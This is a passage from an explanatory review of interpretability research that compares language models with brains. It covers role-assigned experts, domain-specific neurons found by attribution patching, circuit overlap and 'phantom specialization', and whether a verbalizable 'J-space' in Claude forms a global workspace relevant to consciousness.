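The researchers also used localizers, the contrasts neuroscientists use to find a network in an individual brain. They looked for units in the Llama models that responded more to one type of material than to another. The multiple-demand localizer mostly picked out units in the logic expert. The language localizer picked out the language expert in early layers but the world expert in later ones. The theory-of-mind localizer worked less well, perhaps because it used only ten pairs of texts.

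To measure the cost of this design, AlKhamissi and colleagues trained two comparison models on the same data. One was an ordinary model, and the other had four experts per layer but no assigned roles. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K and Minerva), MMLU, and a mixed set of difficult tasks (BBH):

| Base model | Design | GSM8K | Minerva | MMLU | BBH |
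|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | Ordinary | 36.8 | 4.8 | 29.7 | 30.4 |
| Llama 1B | Experts without roles | 30.5 | 3.7 | 27.1 | 27.4 |
| Llama 1B | Experts with roles | 34.7 | 4.6 | 31.2 | 29.8 |
| Llama 3B | Ordinary | 58.0 | 14.4 | 48.6 | 44.1 |
| Llama 3B | Experts without roles | 51.6 | 12.3 | 45.2 | 42.2 |
| Llama 3B | Experts with roles | 57.2 | 13.0 | 45.4 | 42.0 |

Splitting the model into experts lowered its scores. Assigning roles to the experts recovered about nine-tenths of the average loss in the smaller model but less than half in the larger one. The paper's claim that the design matches or outperforms comparable models is therefore fair when compared with models whose experts have no roles, but generous when compared with the ordinary 3-billion-parameter model.

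### Why a router's categories differ from human ones

A router lets different experts process different tokens, but having a router doesn't determine what the tokens sent to each expert have in common. Dividing them by subject is often inefficient. Suppose a layer has two experts and the text is half law and half chemistry. In both subjects, half the tokens are common words like "the" and half are technical terms. Dividing the tokens by subject or by type of word would give each expert an equal load. But if common words need the same processing in both subjects, dividing by type of word is more efficient, because only one expert has to learn that processing instead of both.

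Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern for single tokens. In OLMoE and Qwen3, words such as "the", "which" and "suppose" went to the same committee members across domains, while technical terms were spread over many experts. This was a case study without interventions, but it suggests that routers respond partly to a word's function in a sentence. A search for experts in subjects such as chemistry would miss this kind of specialization.

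Explicitly training experts on human categories doesn't always make them specialize in those categories. AlKhamissi and colleagues also applied their three-stage training to the more common design, in which the experts share attention and only the MLPs are separate. The intended roles appeared in the 1-billion-parameter Llama model and partly in two smaller models. They did not appear in the two largest models, with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, although these also had routers and were trained on the same labels.

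## Whether different kinds of reasoning use different neurons

Even with labelled training text, the experts in AlKhamissi's model did not always specialize as intended. Ordinary language models have no such labels and no router, but training may still produce specialized parts in them. How specialized these parts look depends heavily on whether researchers examine single neurons or whole attention heads and MLP blocks.

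### Faces, objects and language

In 2022 Katharina Dobs, Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues trained convolutional networks, a common design for processing images, to recognize both faces and objects. Nothing in the design kept the two tasks apart, but during training the networks split into one subnetwork for faces and another for objects.

In 2025 Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues, who later built the brain-like experts, applied a localizer from neuroscience to ordinary language models. They found units that responded selectively to language and showed that language tasks depended on them. The same approach gave mixed results for reasoning. Michael Hanna and colleagues (2026) compared circuits for grammar, word forms and word meanings with circuits for reasoning and recalling facts, and found some separation. But they treated all reasoning as one category, while the brain uses different networks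 for different kinds of reasoning.

### 46 tasks in six models

In August 2026, Han and colleagues reported a finer comparison. They chose 46 tasks from four domains and matched each domain to a human brain network:

| Domain | Tasks | Brain network | Example of a paired problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | Language | "The actresses" (stand) / "The actress" (stands) |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | Multiple-demand | 132 − 129 / 130 − 129 |
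| Physical reasoning | 9 | Intuitive physics | A rubber duck in a bath (floats) / an iron chain in a pool (sinks) |
| Social reasoning | 9 | Theory of mind | Ali won a competition (joyful) / Ali lost it (sad) |

The intuitive physics network consists of brain regions that respond when people reason about the physical world. Many of the 46 tasks have not been tested against brain activity, so Han and colleagues describe their assignments of tasks to domains as hypotheses. For example, they placed moral judgments in the social domain based on the theory-of-mind network's general role.

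The six models came from four families and had between 24 and 123 billion parameters. For each task, the researchers used only problems where the model answered both versions of a pair correctly. They then scored every MLP neuron by attribution patching:

score = (z_original − z_alternative) · g

Here z is the neuron's activity just before the answer on each version of the problem. The gradient g is the rate at which the model's preference for the right answer changes with the neuron's activity. A neuron scores highly if its activity differs between the two versions and the difference matters for the answer. The researchers summed each neuron's scores over all the problems in a task and kept the top 0.1% of neurons, which was between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model.

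Pairs of tasks from the same domain had an average Jaccard index of 12.9%, compared with 3.0% for pairs from different domains. By the formula used earlier for experts, same-domain pairs shared about 23% of their top neurons and different-domain pairs about 6%. An algorithm that sorted the tasks into four groups using only neuron overlap closely matched the four intended domains, scoring 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance.

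The paper does not give a chance level for the overlap. If each task's neurons were a random share p of the model, the expected index would be about p / (2 − p), or 0.05% for the top 0.1%. Most of the top neurons differ between domains, but tasks from different domains still overlap about 60 times more than random sets would. This comparison uses the paper's raw averages, as the researchers rescaled the overlaps only for a diagram. The selected neurons are concentrated in the middle and late layers, but this accounts for little of the difference. Even if they all came from a quarter of the layers, the chance level would be only about 0.2%.

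The separation also weakens when the sets include more neurons:

| Neurons kept per task | Same domain | Different domains | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.03% |
| Top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% |
| Top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| Top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% |

Han and colleagues point out that larger sets overlap more for purely mathematical reasons, but this explains only part of the increase. Between the top 0.1% and the top 5%, the index for different domains rises by 7.2 points and the chance level by only 2.5. The highest-scoring neurons are fairly specific to a domain, but once the sets include weaker neurons, tasks from different domains overlap almost as much as tasks from the same domain.

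### Damaging one domain's neurons

To test whether the models depend on these neurons, Han and colleagues selected the top 0.1% for one task and altered them while the model did another. They replaced each neuron's activity with its activity on the alternative version of the same problem. This lowered accuracy by 25.9 percentage points on average when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains. The table gives the average losses by domain:

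| Domain | Own neurons altered, loss on own tasks | Own neurons altered, loss on other domains' tasks | Other domains' neurons altered, loss on own tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

The average of 25.9 mostly reflects formal reasoning, which has so many tasks that it supplies 380 of the 580 within-domain pairs. Giving each domain equal weight lowers the average to 19.1. Some of the formal tasks are also closely related, such as the same sums written in digits and in words, and would probably share neurons even if formal reasoning as a whole had no neurons of its own.

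The social result is much weaker than the others. Altering social neurons harmed social tasks about twice as much as altering other domains' neurons did, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.146). The difference between how much altering social neurons harmed social tasks and other tasks was also not significant (p = 0.074). With only nine social tasks, the test could easily miss a real effect of this size, so the evidence is inconclusive.

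The method of replacement also matters a lot. The two versions of an arithmetic problem have the same grammar, so a neuron that tracks only grammar will have nearly the same activity on both. Replacing one value with the other then changes almost nothing, even if the model needs the neuron to read the problem. The tiny effect of language neurons on other domains is therefore partly built into the test. Mean and zero ablation don't have this problem, because they remove the neuron's usual activity whether or not it differs between the two versions. The researchers ran all three methods on Qwen2.5-32B, and each cell gives the loss on the same domain's tasks followed by the loss on other domains' tasks:

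| Neurons altered | Value from the alternative problem | Average value | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

The losses still fall mainly on the neurons' own domain, so the separation between language and formal reasoning is not an artifact of the replacement, but they are much smaller. Han and colleagues explain that a value from the alternative problem misleads the model because that problem has a different answer. Brain damage is more like setting neurons to zero. Zeroing a typical physical or social task's top neurons lowers scores on the other tasks in its domain by only a few points, far less than the loss in patients who lose one ability almost completely.

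Language neurons matter little outside language tasks, yet removing the language expert from AlKhamissi's model damaged nearly everything. The choice of tasks probably explains the difference. Five of the eight language tasks test agreement, such as whether "stand" or "stands" follows the subject. The top neurons for these tasks probably help the model choose the right form of a word, which it doesn't need to do to solve an arithmetic problem. Understanding the problem may depend on other neurons that these tasks don't pick out.

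In a more natural test, the researchers asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. They set the top 5% of one domain's neurons to zero while the model wrote its answer. Without the language neurons, the model still got the physics right but made grammatical errors. It wrote grammatical sentences with wrong conclusions when the physical neurons were removed instead. This is a double dissociation in ordinary use, although it was shown on only one question.

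### Could shared vocabulary explain the groups?

Tasks from one domain often use similar words. Physical problems mention objects and materials, while social ones mention people and feelings. A model could therefore use similar neurons for two tasks because the texts have similar meanings, not because it reasons about them in the same way.

Han and colleagues also grouped the tasks by prompt similarity instead of neuron overlap. The best of four similarity measures compared whole sentences and scored 0.39 against the intended domains, half the score for neuron overlap. The vectors that Qwen2.5-32B assigns to tokens before its first layer scored only 0.04. Belonging to the same domain still predicted neuron overlap after the researchers adjusted for each similarity measure, but the effect was much smaller with the sentence measure (a coefficient of 0.14) than with the other three (0.38 to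 0.47). The meaning of the prompts therefore seems to explain some of the grouping, and a better measure of meaning might explain more.

These controls compare the prompts but not the answers. The researchers measured neurons at the last token before the answer, and answers within a domain can be very similar. For example, most arithmetic problems and many of the code problems end in a number. Tasks could therefore share neurons that favour similar answers without sharing the computation that produces those answers. Comparing tasks that need different reasoning but have the same possible answers would help to show whether the shared neurons reflect the reasoning or the answers.

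The researchers ran the same analysis on GPT-2, a much older model with 124 million parameters. It got both versions of a pair right 77% of the time in language, but only 3% to 9% of the time in the three reasoning domains. Guessing would give 25%. GPT-2 did worse than guessing in the reasoning domains because it usually preferred the same answer to both versions. Its neurons separated language from the three kinds of reasoning, but not the kinds of reasoning from one another.

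Han and colleagues conclude that the finer groups depend on a model being able to solve the tasks. The GPT-2 result shows that the method doesn't find four groups in every model, even though GPT-2 can represent the meanings of many of the same words. It is weaker evidence that ability explains the difference, because GPT-2 is about 200 to 1,000 times smaller than the other models and differs from them in many other ways. An early training checkpoint of one of the large models would be a better comparison, because it would have the same size and design but couldn't yet solve the problems.

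### Neurons the score cannot find

Attribution patching can miss a neuron that the task depends on if the neuron's activity is the same on both prompts. Suppose a neuron marks a problem as arithmetic and has an activity of 5 on both 132 − 129 and 130 − 129. If the gradient g is 2, its score is (5 − 5) · 2 = 0, although setting its activity to zero might reduce the model's preference for the right answer by about 10. A neuron that responds to the first number might go from 3 on the first problem to 1 on the second and, with the same g, score (3 − 1) · 2 = 4.

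If c stays at 1 and x changes from 4 to 3 in the earlier two-unit network, unit 1's activity goes from 4 to 3, so it gets a positive score. Unit 2 stays at 0 and gets a score of zero. If c is 0 instead, only unit 2 gets a positive score. The method correctly identifies that the two contexts use different units, but it gives c a score of zero in both cases, although c determines which unit is active. Han and colleagues' results are therefore evidence about the separate-parts claim but provide almost no evidence about whether a task representation selects the parts. Testing that would require comparing two tasks on the same data, as Mohapatra and Bassett did with their questions about arrows.

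The same limitation could make the domains look more separate than they are. Neurons that help with every kind of problem, for example by detecting that an answer comes next, may have the same activity on both versions of each pair. They would then be missing from every task's set, and so from the overlap between domains. The mean and zero ablations don't solve this, because the researchers applied them only to neurons that attribution patching had already selected.

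### Why whole components look shared

In Li and Subramani's experiments, removing a task's own circuit and removing another task's had very different effects when the circuits were made of single neurons, but similar effects when they were made of whole heads and MLP blocks. This contrast remained when they replaced activity with its average instead of zero. Their neuron result agrees with Han's in much smaller models and on a different set of tasks.

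The size of the parts being compared, whether neurons or whole blocks, explains much of this. Suppose an MLP block has 10,000 neurons, of which 20 matter for addition and another 20 for judging emotions. The two tasks share no neurons, and damage to either set impairs only one task. But they do share the block, so removing the whole block impairs both.

In some of the models, the component circuits also could not differ much. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks and 208 attention heads. For each example, Li and Subramani kept the top 10% of components, or 24, and typically 20 or more of these were MLP blocks. Any two selections of 20 blocks from 26 share at least 14. This can't be the whole explanation, because the circuits for the two Llama models contained more heads than blocks and were no more specific. But a large overlap between Gemma circuits is only weak evidence that the tasks use the same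 computation.

Studies of circuits at this level have often concluded that models reuse parts across tasks. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Jack Merullo and colleagues compared the circuits GPT-2 medium uses to identify who receives something and to name an object's colour. About 78% of the attention heads in the two circuits were the same. In 2025, Philipp Mondorf and colleagues found that similar text-editing operations had overlapping circuits, and that they could combine these circuits to represent more complex operations. Being able to combine circuits is better evidence for reusable parts than overlap alone.

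Li and Subramani object that two circuits may share a component because every task needs it. In Llama-3.2-3B, they found 17 components shared by all six of their task circuits: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of the heads directed most of its attention to the marker at the start of the text. Another attended to the relevant parts of the prompt, giving 34% of its attention to the digits in addition problems and 47% to the names in sentences about two people. This second head may be useful in both tasks, but it would be misleading to call its presence a shared algorithm for addition and grammar.

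Removing only the components that two circuits shared usually did the most damage. Addition was an exception, and it seems to have some components of its own even at this level. It lost 95% of its accuracy after the removal of components that belonged to its circuit but not to another task's, while the other tasks lost an average of 25% of theirs.

### Neurons that change from example to example

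Li and Subramani doubt that neuron circuits describe how a model performs a task, because only about 4% of a typical example's circuit recurs in at least half of the examples. Han and colleagues' method does not show this variation. It adds up each neuron's scores over all examples before choosing the top neurons, so a neuron can enter a task's set by scoring very high on a few examples.

The 4% is a share of a very large circuit. In Gemma 2 2B, the top 10% comes to about 24,000 neurons per example. An average of 2,242 neurons, or 0.9% of the model's total, recurred often enough to join the task's circuit, whereas Han's sets contain 0.1% of a model's neurons. The two findings are therefore compatible if each task has a small core of recurring, specialized neurons and a much larger and more variable group around it.

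Removing only the recurring neurons made the models considerably worse at most of the tasks. One exception was identifying who receives something, which the models still got right, probably because the recurring neurons respond to the fixed wording of the sentence and other neurons respond to the particular names.

Li and Subramani examined this possibility by splitting Gemma's activity into sparse-autoencoder features. Removing the 256 features that recurred in this task left accuracy at 100%, whereas removing each sentence's own top features made the right name at least 100,000 times less likely. They conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary with the sentence. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the second procedure removes more features, but it suggests that a set of features can recur throughout a task without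 determining the answer.

Using features instead of neurons did not generally remove the trade-off. In this model, features were about as specific to a task as neurons, with gaps of 28.3% and 29.7% of the original accuracy. Features recurred somewhat more often, but most of the improvement came from addition, where the recurring share rose from 4% to 41%. Feature circuits were about a tenth the size of neuron circuits, so they may be easier to study even if they are not much more stable.

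The method of selecting a circuit also affects the result. Li and Subramani used two methods, which calculate the gradient differently. The circuits of heads and blocks that the two methods found for the same task had an average Jaccard index of only 0.23. One method gave an index of 0.56 for circuits from two different tasks, so the choice of method could change these circuits more than the choice of task did. For circuits of neurons, the index between the two methods on the same task was 0.16, whereas circuits for different tasks barely overlapped.

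### Many circuits for one computation

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether circuits with different parts also work differently, by keeping the task the same and changing only how common the words were. The model's input was five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and it had to continue with the target. The same rule applies to rare and common words, so there is no obvious need for a separate mechanism for each.

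The researchers used five Pythia models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. They divided the words into four frequency bands and added a control condition that mixed the bands. For each model and condition, they extracted a circuit from each of three freshly generated sets of sequences, which gave 5 · 5 · 3 = 75 circuits. The extraction method starts with all the connections between components and goes through them one at a time, removing a connection if doing so barely changes the model's predictions.

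The circuits differed between bands, and in the four larger models those for rarer words were consistently bigger. In the model with 410 million parameters, they kept 4.9% of the connections for the rarest band and 4.1% for the most common. These differences don't show that the circuits specialize in rare words, because when the researchers tested each circuit on other bands, the connections specific to one band were useful for the others too. The connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers could also swap internal activity between bands without disrupting the computation.

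Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialization, meaning that circuits differ in structure but not in what they do. It can arise when a network has more than one route for the same information. Suppose connections A and B each carry a signal of 1, and the model answers correctly if the total is at least 1. If the method tests A first, removing it lowers the total from 2 to 1 and the answer is still correct, so the method removes A. Removing B would then lower the total to 0, so B stays. If the method starts with B, it keeps A instead. The two circuits share no connections, yet either works on every input. In a real model, small differences between prompts can determine which of two such connections the method keeps.

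Repeated extractions from the same band also gave different circuits, as expected under this explanation. A common way of testing circuits can hide this variation. Many researchers keep every connection that leaves a selected component, rather than only the selected connections. Testing this way raised the measured accuracy of some of Makou and colleagues' circuits by up to 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of that performance came from connections that the extraction method had removed.

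The experiment covers one simple copying task in fairly small models. It shows that a difference in structure doesn't prove that two circuits perform different computations, but it doesn't show that circuits for different tasks usually perform the same one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the same problem exhaustively in a tiny network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, which computed whether exactly one of two inputs was 1. They found 85 different circuits in this network that gave the right answer every time.

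Different models can also solve the same task with different parts. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, studied the task of identifying who receives something in three models with about a billion active parameters each. Removing heads that attend to the previous token lowered accuracy by 82 percentage points in Pythia, but raised it by 6 in OLMo and by 26 in OLMoE. OLMo depended most on heads that attend to the person giving the object, and OLMoE on heads that attend to the recipient. Xu chose the heads by what they attend to, so each model may also rely on heads that this selection missed.

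This doesn't conflict with Han and colleagues' finding that the pattern of overlap was similar in all six models, with an average rank correlation of 0.70 between two models. Models may be more alike in which tasks share neurons than in how they perform any one task. For example, two models could each use similar neurons for addition and multiplication but do the calculations differently.

Phantom specialization is also a smaller threat to Han's main result than it may appear. Attribution patching scores neurons with the whole network in place, so it can give high scores to two neurons that do the same job instead of discarding one. The researchers also tested whether altering one task's neurons harmed other tasks, rather than relying on overlap between the tasks' neurons. The threat is more serious for Li and Subramani's finding that the top neurons vary between examples. If several neurons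 can carry the same information, two examples may have different top neurons even though the model processes both in the same way.

### What granularity does not reconcile

The findings of specialized neurons and shared components do not contradict each other, because they concern parts of different sizes. This difference also makes the findings easier to reconcile with the evidence that a task changes how shared attention heads work. Han and colleagues scored only MLP neurons, so attention heads could serve many domains while the neurons that process their output are more specialized. In principle, a single neuron could also serve two domains separately through different directions of activity, as Saha and colleagues found in recurrent networks.

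It is less clear whether the specialization follows whole domains. Han's results suggest that it does, since tasks as different as arithmetic and computer code share many neurons. But in Li and Subramani's experiments, neuron circuits barely overlapped, except those for two sets of science questions from the same benchmark. Even the circuits for addition and true-or-false logic barely overlapped, though Han would count both tasks as formal reasoning. This is weak evidence against a common set of neurons for formal reasoning, because the small models were often poor at the logic task and removing its circuit had little effect.

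The main disagreement is over whether the specialized neurons contribute enough to the computation to count as a modular organization. Han and colleagues think they do, and suggest that training favours separate neurons because they keep different computations from interfering with one another, though the study did not test this explanation. Brains are also under pressure to limit the energy their active neurons use, which next-token training does not impose. Separate neurons in a language model would therefore show that specialization can arise without that pressure.

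In Han's experiments, a small set of neurons was clearly specialized for a domain but accounted for a limited part of the performance, while a larger set accounted for more but also mattered to other domains. Altering the top 0.1% of neurons for a task in Qwen2.5-32B lowered accuracy by 18.3 points on the domain's other tasks and by 2.0 points elsewhere. Altering the top 5% raised the losses to 43.0 and 16.6 points. Li and Subramani saw the same trend in their models, where the advantage of removing a task's own neurons shrank from 29.4 to 18.1 points as the circuits grew. Their small models may have had to reuse neurons for lack of space. Measuring how often neurons recur from example to example in models as large as Han's would show whether greater size produces a stable set for each domain or only more neurons to choose from.

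## A shared workspace and specialized processors

If the neurons of a language model specialize as much as Han and colleagues think, something still has to carry results from one specialized group to another. Global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness that Bernard Baars set out in 1988, describes how brains might do this. On this account, the brain contains many specialized processors that work in parallel, mostly without awareness. They compete to place information in a workspace that can hold very little, and the workspace broadcasts its contents to all of them. People are conscious of whatever the workspace contains at the time.

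Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe the version of global workspace theory they developed with Jean-Pierre Changeux, in which neurons with long-range connections form the workspace. Experimenters recognize the workspace by two signs, ignition and limited capacity. In ignition, the activity a stimulus causes either dies away or suddenly spreads and sustains itself about a quarter of a second after the stimulus appears. Limited capacity is why people concentrating on one thing can fail to notice someone in a gorilla suit.

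### Four conditions for a workspace

In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues drew 14 indicators of consciousness from several scientific theories and used them to assess AI systems. As *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) recounts, they concluded that no existing system was conscious but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one that had the indicators. Four of the indicators come from global workspace theory. Butlin, Long, Derek Shiller and Dillon Plunkett give a modified version in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of responses that Anthropic invited to its own research:

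| Condition | What the system needs | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Modules | Specialized subsystems that do sophisticated work in parallel | Modularity |
| Bottleneck | A workspace with limited capacity and a mechanism that selects what enters | Gating |
| Global broadcast | A way to send the workspace's contents to every module | Modularity |
| Selection | Entry that depends on what the workspace already contains, so that it can direct the modules | Both |

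The 2023 version described the last condition as attention that lets the workspace query modules in turn. For example, if the workspace holds the problem 3² − 2, a multiplication module could respond with 9, which would then bring in a subtraction module. The workspace's contents act as the gating signal, much as a goal in the prefrontal cortex biases other regions in Miller and Cohen's account.

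Global broadcast sends information to every module, so it has a clear meaning only in a system that has modules. Butlin and colleagues point out that it is less clear what global broadcast would mean in a network of many overlapping circuits.

### The residual stream as a candidate

A transformer's residual stream resembles a workspace in that anything one layer adds to it is available to all later layers. But components don't have to compete to write to it, since one component's output does not have to displace another's. The stream also carries nearly everything the model passes from layer to layer, including the low-level bookkeeping that the theory assigns to unconscious processing. If being in the residual stream were enough to count as being in the workspace, the bottleneck would keep almost nothing out.

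The stream's fixed number of dimensions may limit its capacity by crowding signals together, but this is different from competition, in which a winning signal would suppress the others. Suppose a stream with two dimensions carries three signals, along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). If the first two are active with a strength of 1 and the third is absent, a component that reads the third direction still gets 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.42. Both active signals are still in the stream, but the three signals have become harder to tell apart.

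The broadcast is also incomplete, because a layer's result reaches only the layers above it. Attention makes the result available at later tokens, but still only to those higher layers. The information can reach the first layers only if the model writes it as a token, which then returns as input. The brain's workspace, by contrast, sends information back to the processors that supplied it.

### Finding directions that lead to words

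Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, proposed a much smaller candidate within the residual stream. They began with reportability, since researchers usually find out whether people were conscious of something by asking them. In Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, they looked for directions of activity that make the model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. Their method, the Jacobian lens, has three steps:

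1. For a given layer, calculate how a tiny change to the residual stream at one token would change the final layer's stream at that token and at every later one. The table of these rates of change is called a Jacobian.
2. Average the tables over many token positions and 1,000 prompts. Call the result J.
3. Multiply J by W, the matrix that turns the final stream into logits. Each row of the product is a direction for one token in the vocabulary.

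To read a state h, the researchers calculate

lens(h) = softmax( W · norm( J · h ) )

where norm rescales the vector and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The tokens with the highest scores are the words that h generally disposes the model to say.

Averaging over contexts removes context-dependent effects. Suppose one direction raises the logit for "eight" by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half, while a second direction raises the logit for "spider" by 0.5 in every context. Their average effects are 0 and 0.5, so only the second direction has a stable connection to a word.

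Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of states that a few of these directions can produce together. They usually allow up to 25 directions, each with a positive strength. The J-space is not a subspace in the usual sense, because there are more tokens than dimensions and the directions together may span the whole stream. It has no neurons of its own, whereas Dehaene and Naccache's theory predicts dedicated workspace neurons in the brain. Its content became meaningful about 38% of the way through the model and mostly reflected the next token after about 92%.

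### Which computations read from it

Changing the directions changes what the model reports, as expected, because they were chosen for their effect on words. Changing them also affects reasoning the model doesn't write down, which is more informative. When Claude completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions, and the answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps succeeded on 70% of 50 two-step questions.

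To compare the J-space with the rest of the stream, the researchers represented each intermediate concept without using the lens, then split this representation into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part explained only about 10% to 15% of the representation's variance, but swapping it redirected 61% of answers. Swapping the remainder redirected 28%, and only 6% when the researchers also kept the concept's J-space activity at its original values.

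Several operations can also use the same direction. Replacing the "France" direction with the "China" direction changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 such operations on countries, months, animals and numbers, swapping directions produced the intended answer in only 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. This is evidence that some operations share a direction, but the sharing falls far short of a broadcast to every later computation.

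Some computations appear to bypass the J-space. In one experiment, Claude had to continue text with lines of roughly equal length, which requires tracking the number of characters. No numbers appeared in the J-space, and swapping the directions that represent numbers did not move the line break. When Claude was asked how long a line was, numbers appeared and the same swap changed the answer. The text was identical, so the task determined whether the count entered the J-space, a form of gating whose mechanism Gurnee and colleagues say they have not identified.

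A similar experiment with language is less conclusive. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" made Claude misreport a passage's language, but it still continued the passage in Spanish. The researchers made this swap only at the question's tokens, so the continuation could have used the unaltered J-space at the passage's tokens.

The researchers also removed the ten most active J-space directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to say. Removing them across a wide band of layers brought accuracy on two-step questions close to zero but hardly affected sentiment classification or multiple-choice questions. This is a single dissociation, so two-step questions may simply be more fragile. A comparison using the same mathematics problems partly addresses this possibility, because the removal did much less damage when Claude could write out its steps.

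The weights also provide some evidence of broadcast. In the middle layers, the next MLP block amplified J-space directions up to about ten times as much as random ones. Disabling the 1% of attention heads that best copied these directions between tokens reduced how often Claude reported an inserted concept from 54% to 9%. Disabling random heads caused no such drop. Butlin and colleagues caution that the lens is likely to find influential directions because it selects them for their effect on future output. So their influence alone doesn't show that they share one mechanism.

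### How much fits, and whether anything competes

The number of items in the J-space depends on whether related words are counted separately. About 25 directions were typically active at once, many of them representing related words, and they never explained more than 10% of the variance in the model's activity. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read were visible in the J-space at any point, and only one or two in any single layer. When it read a list of 80 animals, the J-space soon contained nearly all of them, including ones that had not appeared yet. A single colour word then displaced most of them.

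Dehaene and Naccache compare this with the three or four items that people can usually keep in working memory, and suggest that the J-space contains one overall "state of mind" rather than 25 separate thoughts. Butlin and colleagues note that the lens could also miss content, because it only has directions for concepts that correspond to single tokens.

The list experiment is weaker evidence of a bottleneck than it appears from the numbers, because Claude could look back at earlier words through attention and had little reason to keep them in the J-space. Words may have dropped out because they weren't needed there, not because other words displaced them. Claude's difficulty with multi-step arithmetic while keeping another concept active is stronger evidence. However, the drop in performance was moderate, and Claude could keep two simple concepts active at the same token.

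Gurnee and colleagues also tested for something like ignition, which Dehaene and Naccache had found missing from an earlier draft, by replacing the input vector for a country's name with mixtures of two countries' vectors in varying proportions. In early layers, the activity changed gradually with the mixture. From about 38% of the way through the model, it stayed near one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. The residual stream as a whole sharpened in the same way, only slightly later than the J-space. The test also used two rival interpretations of one word, while the theory is about information from different processors competing for the same limited space.

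*From cacophony to hierarchy* treats the J-space as a partial answer to the objection that transformers lack such competition, but only within one forward pass, the computation that produces a single token. The objection still holds for the residual stream as a whole. It is weaker for the J-space, which is selective and whose contents displace one another, but nobody has yet shown what determines which content enters.

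### A set, a stream or a workspace

Butlin and colleagues distinguish three claims that people can conflate when they use the word "workspace". The weakest, which they accept, is that some representations are available for report and flexible reasoning. A stronger claim is that common mechanisms join these representations into a single stream. They see signs of this but are not convinced. The strongest is that the stream also has the features described by global workspace theory, including modules that receive its broadcasts. They regard the modules and the broadcast to them as unproven.

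Gurnee and colleagues similarly concede that they did not find encapsulated modules outside the J-space, and that transformers have no recurrent connections through which a workspace could broadcast back to its sources. Specialized neurons alone are not enough, because the theory requires modules that do substantial work independently.

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, wrote the other main commentary. He was persuaded that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results but took no firm position on whether it resembles a global workspace. He and two collaborators repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba. They replicated the multilingual results but not those for poetry and arithmetic, perhaps because the model was weaker or the team made mistakes.

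On two-step questions, swapping the final answer worked better in Qwen than swapping the intermediate concept. Swapping the intermediate concept could therefore work because the directions for "France" and "Paris" are similar, so that swapping one partly swaps the other. In Claude, swapping the intermediate concept took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer, which makes this explanation less likely there.

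Anthropic invited all these commentators to write, and their requests and early access to drafts shaped some of the work they discuss. Nanda's replication is the most independent evidence they offer because it uses another company's model.

### From a workspace to consciousness

Even meeting all four conditions would be evidence of consciousness only if global workspace theory is right about people, and if any system organized this way is conscious, whatever it is made of.

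Dehaene and Naccache hold that being conscious of something consists entirely in its entering the workspace. Many philosophers instead follow Ned Block, who in 1995 distinguished access consciousness, the availability of information for reasoning and report, from phenomenal consciousness, what an experience feels like. Gurnee and colleagues limit their claim to functions associated with access and take no position on experience.

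Butlin and colleagues explain why the theory could be right about people but not apply to Claude. Researchers developed it mainly by comparing conscious and unconscious states in humans. This method can't identify anything present in both states, even if consciousness depends on it. For example, living cells or the regulation of a body could be necessary for consciousness, but no experiment that only varies what a healthy person notices would reveal this.

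The same evidence could also lead to a different conclusion under another theory. Recurrent processing theory requires later stages of processing to feed back to earlier ones, which never happens within a transformer's forward pass. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the number of processing steps may be what matters, and a deep stack of layers could also provide many steps, but this would change the theory as usually stated.

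## What the missing anatomy changes

Besides lacking feedback within a forward pass, a transformer differs from a brain in where functions are located, how parts connect, how a control signal reaches them and what resources an inactive part uses. These differences change what researchers can conclude from damaging a network, because most of the reasoning about damage comes from studies of injured brains. They don't determine whether the network contains functionally specialized parts.

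### Location and wiring

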